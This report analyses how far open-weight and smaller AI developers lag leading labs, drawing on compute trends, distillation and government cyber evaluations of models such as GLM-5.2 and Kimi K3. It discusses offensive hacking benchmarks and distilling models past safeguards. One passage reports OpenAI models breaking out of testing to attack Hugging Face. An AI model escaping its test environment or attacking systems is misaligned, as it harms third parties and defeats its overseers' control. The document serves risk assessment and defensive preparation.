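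The assumption about compute is fairly safe for general models. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), by Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, put the largest data centres at about 300,000 H100-equivalents (a unit based on one of Nvidia's AI chips), under 2% of the world's stock of 15.7 million. The leaders' advantage at any one site therefore comes from having so many chips working together, and most of the world's AI chips are elsewhere. A large training run also needs skilled engineers and good data.

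The labs may not be testing for the right dangers. Pilz and colleagues warn that without rigorous testing, a developer may miss some of its model's dangerous capabilities until many people have access to it. They also distinguish performance, which improves smoothly as compute grows, from capabilities, which can appear abruptly. A lab whose last model failed a test completely may therefore have little idea how close the next one is to passing. Few of the frameworks commit developers to looking for unidentified dangers, so a leading lab could well be the first to develop a capability but learn of it only after others do.

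Pilz and colleagues expect society to prepare for a dangerous capability in the period between its discovery by a leading lab and its spread to malicious users, so it matters whether labs publish what they find. They suggest that governments require leading developers to share information about their models. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's architecture and data in 2019 but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. Keeping methods secret slows other developers and so gives society more time to prepare, but society can't make use of that time if labs also keep their test results secret.

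### How fast a fixed capability gets cheaper

The length of the warning depends heavily on how quickly training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of g each year, a tenfold fall takes 12 × ln(10) / ln(g) months. Researchers disagree widely about g.

In the best-known estimate, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) found that the compute language models needed to reach a given performance fell roughly threefold a year from 2012 to 2023. Tadepalli gives their result as a halving every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. The estimate covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model first learns from a huge body of text. Developers have since put much more effort into post-training, so for recent models the compute needed has probably fallen faster than threefold a year.

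Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single capability scale. They used three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much extra compute raises capability, then calculated how much recent progress compute could not explain. Their central estimate was that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold each year. The estimate depends heavily on which Llama family is used, and the full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold.

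*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical governance team, used a simpler method on models from 2023 to 2025. For each of several capability levels, it fitted a line through the models that had reached that level with less compute than any before them. The compute needed to reach a given level fell by a median of 16-fold a year, and by nearly 60-fold using a weighted average.

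Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* offers a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Source | Time for a tenfold fall | Time for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | 25 months | 50 months |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues (2025) | 15 months | 31 months |
| 10× | Epoch AI, best guess | 12 months | 24 months |
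| 16× | MIRI, median | 10 months | 20 months |
| 60× | MIRI, weighted average | 7 months | 13 months |

The last column applies to a developer with a hundredth of a leading lab's compute. At the sixfold rate, it could match the lab's model after about 31 months if its methods and data were equally good. If it also doubled its own compute every year, the wait would fall to about 22 months. The wait is also shorter when the gap is measured in spending rather than compute, because computing power per dollar has doubled about every two years. At the sixfold rate, this would cut the time needed to close a tenfold gap from 15 months to 13.

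MIRI's approach is the most relevant to outside actors because it measures how quickly anyone catches up, including through distillation, which means training on a better model's outputs. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded models they knew to be distilled. But MIRI's estimates are also the least reliable, with rates for individual capability levels ranging from about twofold to about 30,000-fold a year.

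A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that the post relied on models such as xAI's Grok 3, which used a lot of compute for its ability and was therefore easy to beat. When the author removed Grok 3 and one of the Llama models, the weighted average fell to 44× per year, while the median stayed at 16×. The same commenter pointed out that developers increasingly train their models to do well on benchmarks, which makes catching up look faster than it is. The author's overall estimate was 20× per year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

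The highest rate also looks implausible over a longer period. Suppose a model as good as GPT-4 took 10²⁵ FLOP to train in 2023. After three years of 60-fold gains a year, matching it would take about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or roughly $80 of computing at the previous section's chip prices. At sixfold a year it would cost about $80,000, and at threefold about $640,000. The 60-fold rate could perhaps hold for a year just after a wasteful model sets a record, but it is a poor basis for planning several years ahead.

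Small developers may also gain less than these averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the historical gains to changes that help more at larger scales. In its experiments, a modern transformer (the design behind today's language models) was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Two such changes, the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data, made up 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. If that pattern holds at today's scales, a developer with a small budget gets only part of the benefit. However, Epoch AI notes that the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP and that the result relies on extrapolating to 10²³.

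Epoch AI thinks better training data also explains much of the progress. The need for good data could slow outsiders down, since the leading labs spend billions of dollars on it. But outsiders could also progress faster by training on a better model's answers, which are a cheap source of good data.

I would not put much weight on any single row of the table.

 

The estimates agree that a given capability takes less compute over time, which is a problem for a fixed compute threshold. A capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, the threshold in California's law, would take 10²⁵ in 7 to 25 months. Other developers could then reproduce it while staying well below the threshold. To continue covering it, legislators would have to keep lowering the threshold at the same rate, and each cut would bring more developers under the law. A fixed threshold still covers the largest new models, because the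 leading developers' compute keeps growing. It is therefore much more useful for spotting a capability's first appearance than for tracking its spread.

### Why a distilled copy may differ from the original

Distillation lets an outside actor skip much of this wait. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher model's capabilities with about 3% of the teacher's training compute. A developer that distils a closed model also needs to make fewer discoveries itself, because it benefits from those the leading lab has already made.

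But the copy learns only from the answers its developer can collect. If that developer asks a closed model for working exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), the model's safeguards will block most of the requests. The copy may then pick up the original's general programming skill but little of its skill at writing exploits. The leading lab tests with the safeguards off, so it would have measured an ability that hardly appears in the copy's training data.

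The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Anthropic's safety classifiers may have limited what Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot, learned about developing exploits. Michael Kratsios, a US science adviser, accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's model Fable. The classifiers block advanced requests for help with exploits, so examples of that work would be scarce in any training set built from Fable's answers. British and American government testers found that K3 did well on general benchmarks but trailed the leading US models badly at developing exploits.

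The accusation remains unproven, and the test results can't settle it, because a company that trained its own model on little material about exploits could get the same pattern. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had access to advanced Nvidia chips subject to US export controls. If it did, the extra computing power might explain some of K3's general ability without any distillation.

Researchers at the security company Graphistry similarly suggested that Z.ai had distilled GLM-5.2 from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment. Graphistry and another company, Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 about as good as leading US models at investigating security incidents and finding flaws, yet the government testers found it even weaker than K3 at exploits. Defenders routinely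 need help with investigations and flaw-finding, so closed models probably refuse such requests less often than requests for exploits. The results would fit a model distilled from answers that the safeguards allowed, but they would also fit a model that Z.ai had trained mainly for defensive work.

If the theory is right, a leading lab's test results overstate what a distilled copy can do when it first appears. The copy could later exceed those results, because its owner can train it further, and a model that already programs well should need less training to become good at exploits. A lab could get a better estimate by distilling its own model through its public service, with the safeguards on, and running its dangerous-capability tests on the copy.

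### Why general tests miss specialised biological models

The leading labs may not be ahead in biological tools, which Smith, Rose and colleagues describe in *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk* as narrow but highly capable AI systems trained on biological data. These tools can need very little compute. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge this exception to their argument and give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. It took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 and a millionth of California's threshold. A university can afford that much compute, so having the best biological data and expertise may well matter more than having the most chips.

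The tests used on chatbots don't transfer to DNA models either. Testers can study how much a chatbot helps novices by asking it questions and watching people work with the answers. Evo 2, the DNA model from the previous section, reads and writes DNA sequences, so nobody can ask it in English how to acquire a pathogen. To judge its dangers, a specialist would have to find out whether the sequences it proposes would work, which may require laboratory experiments that are themselves dangerous.

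RAND, a research organisation, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, have assessed AI-enabled biological tools in their Global Risk Index. RAND's follow-up project, *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, warns that a malicious user might engineer a pathogen that evades the immune system by using, for example, tools that design proteins or tools that predict how viruses will mutate. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, therefore treats biological design tools as a different kind of threat from language models.

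Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues write in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index rates each tool's capabilities for misuse, its maturity and its availability. Including the last two is sensible, because a powerful tool that only its makers can operate is a less immediate worry than a slightly weaker one that anyone can download and run. Manlangit and colleagues also note that the index doesn't name the tools that reached its final stage. Naming them could help someone looking for a weapon, but withholding the names makes it harder for, say, a DNA synthesis company to prepare for a particular tool.

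An index like this covers developers that the leading labs' frameworks would not, but it can assess only tools that already exist. Its makers would have to keep updating it for it to give much warning.

Leading labs can still learn something about biological tools by testing how well their own models use them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) examines this use, focusing on tools that help with biological design, engineering and experimental planning. An AI agent might choose a suitable protein model, run it and explain the results to someone who could not have used it alone. A lab that gives its agent today's best tools can measure how much expertise the agent replaces, but not what the agent would achieve with a much better tool that a university releases next year.

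### Training spread over many small sites

A large training run is easy to find when it happens in one data centre, but companies are already considering runs across several sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how a run could use 10 gigawatts of power across a dozen sites, thousands of kilometres apart. One company would still control the model, so its safety framework would still apply. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes this from community training, in which many separate participants pool their chips over the internet.

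The main difficulty for a community is that its machines have to keep exchanging updates to the model over slow home internet connections. Epoch AI calculates that with the simplest method and an upload speed of 60 megabits a second, training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take about 5,000 years. Developers reduce the communication needed by letting each machine work alone for many steps before sharing its updates, and by compressing those updates.

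In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe what they call the largest collaborative training run of this kind. Participants could join and leave without approval. They exchanged updates only every 30 steps and compressed them more than 146-fold. Software checked whether each contribution improved the model, which made it harder to cheat or sabotage the run. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) describe training a much smaller model, Pluralis-8B, mostly on consumer graphics cards. The 330 machines took 40 days and reached 63% of the training efficiency of a conventional data centre.

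The last column of this table uses the same rule of thumb as the previous section, six operations per parameter per token.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Who could take part | Approximate compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consilience 40B | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved participants | 3 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Anyone, though the organisers expected at least eight high-end Nvidia B200 chips each | 5 × 10²³ FLOP |
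| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | Anyone, mostly with consumer graphics cards | 3 × 10²² FLOP |

Even Covenant-72B used only about a twentieth of the EU's compute threshold. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B. That is impressive for a model trained over ordinary internet connections, but Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, more than two and a half years earlier. Consilience 40B scored 24.2% on the same exam, no better than guessing among four answers, so pooling compute doesn't guarantee a useful model.

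Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest models trained over the internet had used about a thousandth as much compute as the largest models overall. The compute used in these decentralised runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, while the leaders' had been growing fivefold, so decentralised runs would catch up in five and a half years if both trends continued. Epoch AI doubts that this will happen this decade, mainly because the networks would struggle to gather enough chips. The largest collaborative computing project so far is Folding@home, in which volunteers' computers simulate proteins. At its peak, it could have supplied about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. The Bitcoin network, which pays its participants, has attracted far more equipment, and a similar investment in AI chips could support a run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Larger networks also waste more compute, and one with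 10,000 participants might need six times as much as a conventional run for the same result.

The leading labs should therefore reach new general capabilities well before these communities do. A capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today requires about 200 times the compute of Covenant-72B. If efficiency improved sixfold a year and the networks stopped growing, a run of Covenant's size could reach that capability in about three years. If the networks also kept growing 20-fold a year, they would reach it in about 13 months.

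A community's options after such a warning depend partly on how it trains its model. In the Covenant run, every participant held a complete copy of the model, so the organisers could not have kept it from them after a worrying test result. Pluralis-8B's developers split the model across machines, so a participant needed to hold only part of it. A community that trained this way could at least try to test the finished model before anyone had a full copy.

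## How far open-weight models trail in tests

If training keeps getting cheaper, outside developers should match a leading lab's capabilities after some delay. Testers can measure that delay for open-weight models by running them on the same tasks as older closed models. In mid-2026, British government testers estimated the delay at four to seven months for hacking. In November, two companies reported tests in which open-weight models nearly matched or beat closed ones. The results differ largely because the testers chose different models and tasks.

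### How testers compute a lag

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) defines an open-weight model's lag on a test as the time between the earliest date on which any closed model had scored at least as high and the open-weight model's release. For example, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index of AI ability, a level that GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier, so its lag was 3.4 months. This measure doesn't include the nine-point gap between GLM-5.2 and the best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, which scored 60.

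The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the hacking ability of AI models since 2023. In July 2026 it published its first analysis of how far open-weight models lag, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The analysis covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, each a candidate for the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it was released.

AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 tasks, each requiring a particular skill, such as finding a software flaw or figuring out how a program works without access to its source code. Eighteen tasks suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and eight an expert. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

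The second kind was the cyber range, a simulated computer network that the model tries to break into. AISI's main example, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps in sequence. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. AISI gave each model ten runs of up to 100 million tokens and averaged the number of steps completed.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model used for comparison | Lag |
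|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Narrow tasks | Similar to Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | The Last Ones | Similar to Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Narrow tasks | Similar to Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Worse than Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier | At least 7 months |

AISI summarised these results as a lag of 4 to 7 months. This slightly understates DeepSeek's lag, because Sonnet 4.5 was already seven months old and beat V4-Pro on the range, which by the formula puts V4-Pro at least seven months behind there. The figures still suggest that open-weight models had narrowed the gap, since AISI's internal tests of models released between January and September 2025 had found lags of 6 to 10 months.

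AISI has fewer ranges than narrow tasks, so it treats the range results as weaker evidence. They are also harder to interpret. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. It may have lacked the hacking skill for the next step or been unable to sustain a long plan. Better software around the model might fix the second problem but would probably do less for the first.

The open-weight models were much cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a full run on the range cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, which would help if success were partly luck, but not if the model got stuck at the same step every time. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared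 with $0.28 for V4-Pro.

### Other estimates of the lag

AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested GLM-5.2 separately. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) uses a statistical method from exam design called item response theory. It gives each model i an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

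pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together, from the results of many models on many tests. It can then place models on a common scale even if they weren't all given the same tests. A difference of 400 points on this scale multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves half the tasks at some level of difficulty, a model 400 points higher should solve about 91% of them.

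On this scale, GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which matches the results from AISI's narrow tasks. Its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, so it lagged by about six months. But the individual percentage scores vary widely from test to test.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
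| Rewriting software in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Building exploits (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

GLM-5.2 scored about level with the leading models on science questions, but on exploits it scored less than half as much as Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April. Its developer, Z.ai, also described its coding ability too favourably, placing it between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test that no developer could have trained for.

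Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by about 5.7 months at hacking, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The firm used 291 tasks and had help from ten professional security experts.

*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on Epoch AI's index of general capability. Epoch AI's previous analysis, in October 2025, found a three-month lag. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had earlier put the general gap at four to eight months, using other organisations' data. These sources don't show the gap in general ability clearly narrowing over the past year, although AISI's figures do show this for hacking.

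Epoch AI also measured the gap in points and found that it averaged eight, about the same as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released some eight months apart. The gap can be this large even with a lag of only four months because the best closed models improve in jumps. Just after a jump, the best open-weight model may still match a fairly recent closed model but be far behind the newest one.

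Open-weight models could trail closed ones by fewer months without getting any closer in ability, if the best models are improving faster. One measure of ability is the length of hacking task that the best models can complete 80% of the time. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7 months. At the slower rate, a lag of 6 to 10 months means that closed models can handle tasks 1.7 to 2.4 times as long as open-weight models can. At the faster rate, a lag of 4 to 7 months means tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. This comparison is only an illustration, because AISI's two estimates cover overlapping periods.

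### The joint test of Kimi K3

In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the model's weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports K3's weak scores on exploits and its results on The Last Ones.

One of the tests, ExploitBench from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, has 41 tasks, each based on a real flaw in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model is given information about the flaw and must build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns credit for each stage it reaches, from triggering a crash to being able to run any code on the target, which is the most serious outcome.

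The Decoder reported that K3 scored 32.2% and GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%, while the leading US models averaged 76.2%. K3 never reached the final stage, which the leading US models reached on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. K3 broke through the whole network in one of its ten runs, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven of theirs.

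AISI and CAISI did not calculate a lag from K3's results, and the length of the lag would depend on the measure used. GPT-5.5, released in April, finished the range in three of ten runs, according to Help Net Security. K3 matched it about three months later if finishing once is enough, but K3 had not matched how often GPT-5.5 finished.

One success in ten could be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. But the range has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, whereas each failed attempt on a well-run network would give its staff a chance to notice the attack. AISI and CAISI concluded only that K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own, once someone had given it network access and told it to attack.

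GLM-5.2's results also show that the gap in scores can grow while the lag in time stays the same. In CAISI's report of 8 July, GLM-5.2 scored 36 points below Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. In the joint test later that month, it scored 52 points below the average of the leading US models. Differences in set-up probably explain a little of the increase, since GLM-5.2's own score moved by three points. Most of the increase came from the closed models scoring far higher in the later test. GLM-5.2 still lagged by four months on AISI's narrow tasks, because the lag depends only on when a closed model first reached GLM-5.2's level.

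### Two tests with almost no gap

In November 2026, the AI evaluation company Vals reported a much smaller difference. It built two simulated corporate networks, one where a model had to break in through a public website and one where it had to compromise one company to reach another. According to the news site Mediafax, which relayed a report by WIRED, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, available only to approved partners, achieved about 81% of the goals, and a DeepSeek model that anyone can download achieved 73%. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol.

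Those percentages are averages over the two networks, as The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* explains. On the harder network, the OpenAI model achieved 27 of 31 goals (87%) and DeepSeek achieved 21 (68%). If both networks counted equally towards the averages, the OpenAI model must have achieved about 75% on the easier one and DeepSeek about 78%. DeepSeek would then have led slightly on the easier network and trailed by 19 points on the harder one, producing the average gap of eight points. Each of these results comes from a single network that Vals built, so it could depend heavily on that network's details.

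Vals earns its money by evaluating AI models. It benefits from attention to its tests but has no obvious reason to favor either open-weight or closed models.

The Israeli security company A Security published a test on 23 November in which open-weight models came out ahead. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the company generated web applications with planted flaws and realistic defences, then had its own four-agent hacking system investigate the same 100 leads with each of seven AI models. The two open-weight models were DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, a Z.ai model with much higher cyber scores than GLM-5.2. The other five were commercial models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. Each application environment contained 14 flaws, and each model made three runs. No model could have trained on the applications, because A Security created them for the test.

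DeepSeek found 13 of the 14 flaws (93%) in every run. GLM-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash each found 12 (86%) per run, and the other closed models found fewer. GLM-5.3 was the only model to find every flaw at least once over its three runs. These differences are small, with DeepSeek beating Gemini by an average of one flaw per environment.

DeepSeek cost $0.81 per confirmed flaw, compared with $9.54 for Gemini, $10.49 for GLM-5.3 and $31.85 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These costs cover only the four hacking agents, and A Security calculated GLM-5.3's from official prices but the others' from actual bills. The company was testing which model works best in its own system, and it would gain commercially if a cheap one worked well enough. That makes the test realistic for a company in its position but less suitable for measuring how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones.

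### Why the results differ

A Security's results depend heavily on which closed models it tested. It included none from Anthropic, and one of those it did include was GPT-5.6 Sol, which newer OpenAI models had since overtaken. On 1 December, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a cyber range with much stronger defences than The Last Ones and no planted route of attack. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). An open-weight model could therefore beat GPT-5.6 Sol and still be far behind OpenAI's best. AISI ran Zero Energy with the models' safeguards off and nobody defending the network, so the result does not mean that the Astra models can break into any well-protected company.

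Vals probably did not test OpenAI's strongest hacking model either. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that OpenAI's Daybreak programme for security professionals had two tiers in August. One offered the general model GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber safeguards, and the other offered GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model. OpenAI claims in *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* that the specialised model did better on an internal test of finding unknown flaws and building exploits for them. If OpenAI followed the same pattern with GPT-6, GPT-6 Sol Daybreak is probably the general model. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber separately on 5 November, for selected customers in the higher tier.

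How far an open-weight model appears to trail can depend on which of a company's successive models it is compared with. *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost*, by the security software company Semgrep, tested models on finding a common web flaw, in which an application fails to check whether a user may see a particular record. The score combined how many real flaws a model found and how many of its reports were correct. GLM-5.3 scored 23.8% and Opus 4.8 scored 23.6%, but Opus 5 scored 65.6%. Opus 4.7 and GLM-5.2 also beat their successors, Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.3, which suggests that this test doesn't track general progress very well.

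The gap also depends on the type of task. In an earlier test, GLM-5.2 narrowly beat Claude at finding the same kind of flaw. SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* quotes Drew Dennison, Semgrep's chief technology officer, as saying after that test that Mythos stood out for turning a suspected flaw into a working exploit, and that "Nothing open-weight is close to that." The joint test of K3 a few weeks later supports his claim for exploits in browser software. A Security's task falls between finding flaws and writing browser exploits. Its agents had to exploit the flaws, but they started from leads and worked on web applications, which are usually much easier targets than Chrome.

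Longer tasks also seem to favour closed models. GLM-5.2 lagged further on AISI's range than on the narrow tasks, and DeepSeek fell behind on Vals' harder network. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* similarly found GLM-5.2 strongest on short, self-contained tasks. Irregular works closely with OpenAI, Anthropic and governments, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), so its commercial ties are mostly to developers of closed models.

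A short or easy test can also hide a gap because the best models have no room to do better. In A Security's test, a perfect model could have found only one more flaw per environment than DeepSeek did.

CAISI also ran its agents in a simple, general-purpose scaffold, while A Security used a system it had designed for this kind of hacking. A specialised scaffold can do some of the planning that weaker models seem to struggle with. Dennison said that in Semgrep's tests the scaffold mattered more than the choice of model.

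Safeguards can make a closed model score below its actual ability. AISI and CAISI switched off the system-level safeguards on the US models in the K3 test, so they measured what those models could do at their best. A company that buys ordinary access usually gets the safeguards too. The security firm Hacktron gave several models the same scaffold and asked them to rediscover 15 flaws in a web application. Opus 4.8 found six, GLM-5.2 seven and DeepSeek V4 eight. The older Sonnet 4.6 also beat Opus 4.8. Hacktron guessed that safeguards were partly responsible for Opus 4.8's low score.

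Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini explain in *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up* that Hacktron runs such tests because it wants to depend less on closed models, which might become unavailable or quietly stop helping with security work. But they concluded that the best closed models were still ahead, by a narrow and shrinking margin. The finding that closed models still lead deserves some weight because it goes against what the firm would like to find.

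Testing a lab's model with its safeguards off is better for estimating when other developers will match it. Testing with the safeguards on is closer to the choice an attacker faces, since someone planning a cyberattack may get more help from an open-weight model six months behind than from a better closed model that refuses.

Unequal elicitation, such as giving one model five times as many tokens as another, could create or erase the whole lag in a test. Lyptus Research found that with two million tokens per task, GPT-5.3 Codex could complete half of the tasks that take a human expert 3.1 hours. With ten million tokens, the task length rose to 10.5 hours. Lyptus also estimated that this length doubles every 5.7 months, and at that rate the larger budget was worth about ten months of progress.

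AISI gave open-weight and closed models equal limits, which is fair for comparing models, but someone with a fixed budget could give DeepSeek V4-Pro many more tokens than Opus. dualuse's *DeepSeek v4 thinks different* gives a small example of how extra attempts can help. It took the better of V4-Pro's and GLM-5.1's results on each of ten hacking scenarios, and the combined result matched Opus 4.7. Running both models doubled the number of tokens, and a user would also need a way to tell which attempt had worked.

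AISI said it had probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best performance from them. CAISI likewise did not test a version of GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed. The government figures are still the best estimates of how far open-weight models trail, because AISI and CAISI tested strong closed models under similar conditions on tasks of varying difficulty. The company tests are more useful for showing that an open-weight model is already good enough for some kinds of hacking and costs much less.

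### How much time the lag gives defenders

AISI considers the lag important because it gives defenders time to prepare. People with access to the best closed models can use them to find and repair flaws before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards. If the lag is four to seven months, defenders have roughly that long to make these repairs.

This works only if defenders learn early in that period what the closed model can do, or can use it themselves. In April, Anthropic gave 13 large US companies access to Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. A study of the results, summarised in a post that Mediafax reproduces, found that these companies disclosed about 120% more software flaws than 267 Chinese technology firms, which could not join. They disclosed only about 40% more than 26 large firms outside China. Anthropic chose the participants, so they may have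 been better at using the model than other companies would be. Hospitals and small businesses outside the programme would benefit only when a participant fixed software they used and they installed the update.

Restricted access also makes it unclear which date to measure the lag from. Selected companies got access to Mythos Preview in April, but most people could not use it then. Measuring from April gives a longer lag than measuring from general release. The model can also change under the same name. AISI found that a newer version of Mythos Preview solved a range that no model had solved before, and warned that such updates can noticeably change its estimates.

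Measuring the lag from release also leaves out the time when only the lab had the model. Two OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face in July, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that the company had not yet released, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026). Outside developers were therefore further behind OpenAI than a comparison of released models could show. That extra time helps defenders only if the lab publishes its findings before release.

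The larger problem is that nobody can calculate a lag until the open-weight model exists. AISI measured how long GLM-5.2 took to match Opus 4.6. Defenders who use that figure as a forecast have to assume that the next open-weight model will take about as long to match a newer closed model. AISI warned against assuming this for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever seen. Its figure did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps.

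Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* found similar jumps on an index of models' ability to build exploits and break into realistic systems. Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol scored far above the previous trend, and no open-weight model had reached their level at the time. K3 finished a full range about three months after GPT-5.5 came out, but it achieved none of the most serious exploits, which the leading US models managed on about half the tasks. A defender who had planned for a single lag of four to seven months would have prepared too late for an open-weight model that could finish a range, and possibly too early for one that could achieve the most serious exploits.

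It is therefore safer to treat the lag as a rough guide to how urgently to prepare. An organisation that needs a year to replace vulnerable equipment can't wait for an open-weight model to match the latest closed one, whether the lag is four months or ten.

### Evidence outside cybersecurity

Almost all of this evidence is about hacking, and AISI says its results don't support conclusions about other abilities. Hacking is relatively easy to test, because a computer can check whether an exploit works. Testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon takes much longer and may require laboratory experiments with human participants.

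The non-profit SaferAI compared GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and found it only a few months behind on cyber and biology tasks. The Next Web reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks or the biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish its cyber test, which leaves the comparison with that model incomplete. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos argues that developers should not publish the weights of models with dangerous capabilities. That gives the organisation a reason to emphasise the risks of open-weight models, though it doesn't make the measurements wrong.

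CAISI also tested GLM-5.2 on sensitive biological questions, and it answered more of them, and in more detail, than the US models did. CAISI scored the answers for compliance and detail, but not for correctness, so a confident but useless answer could count as full compliance. The results show that GLM-5.2's biology safeguards are weaker, but they don't measure how much biology it knows or how many months it trails the US models.

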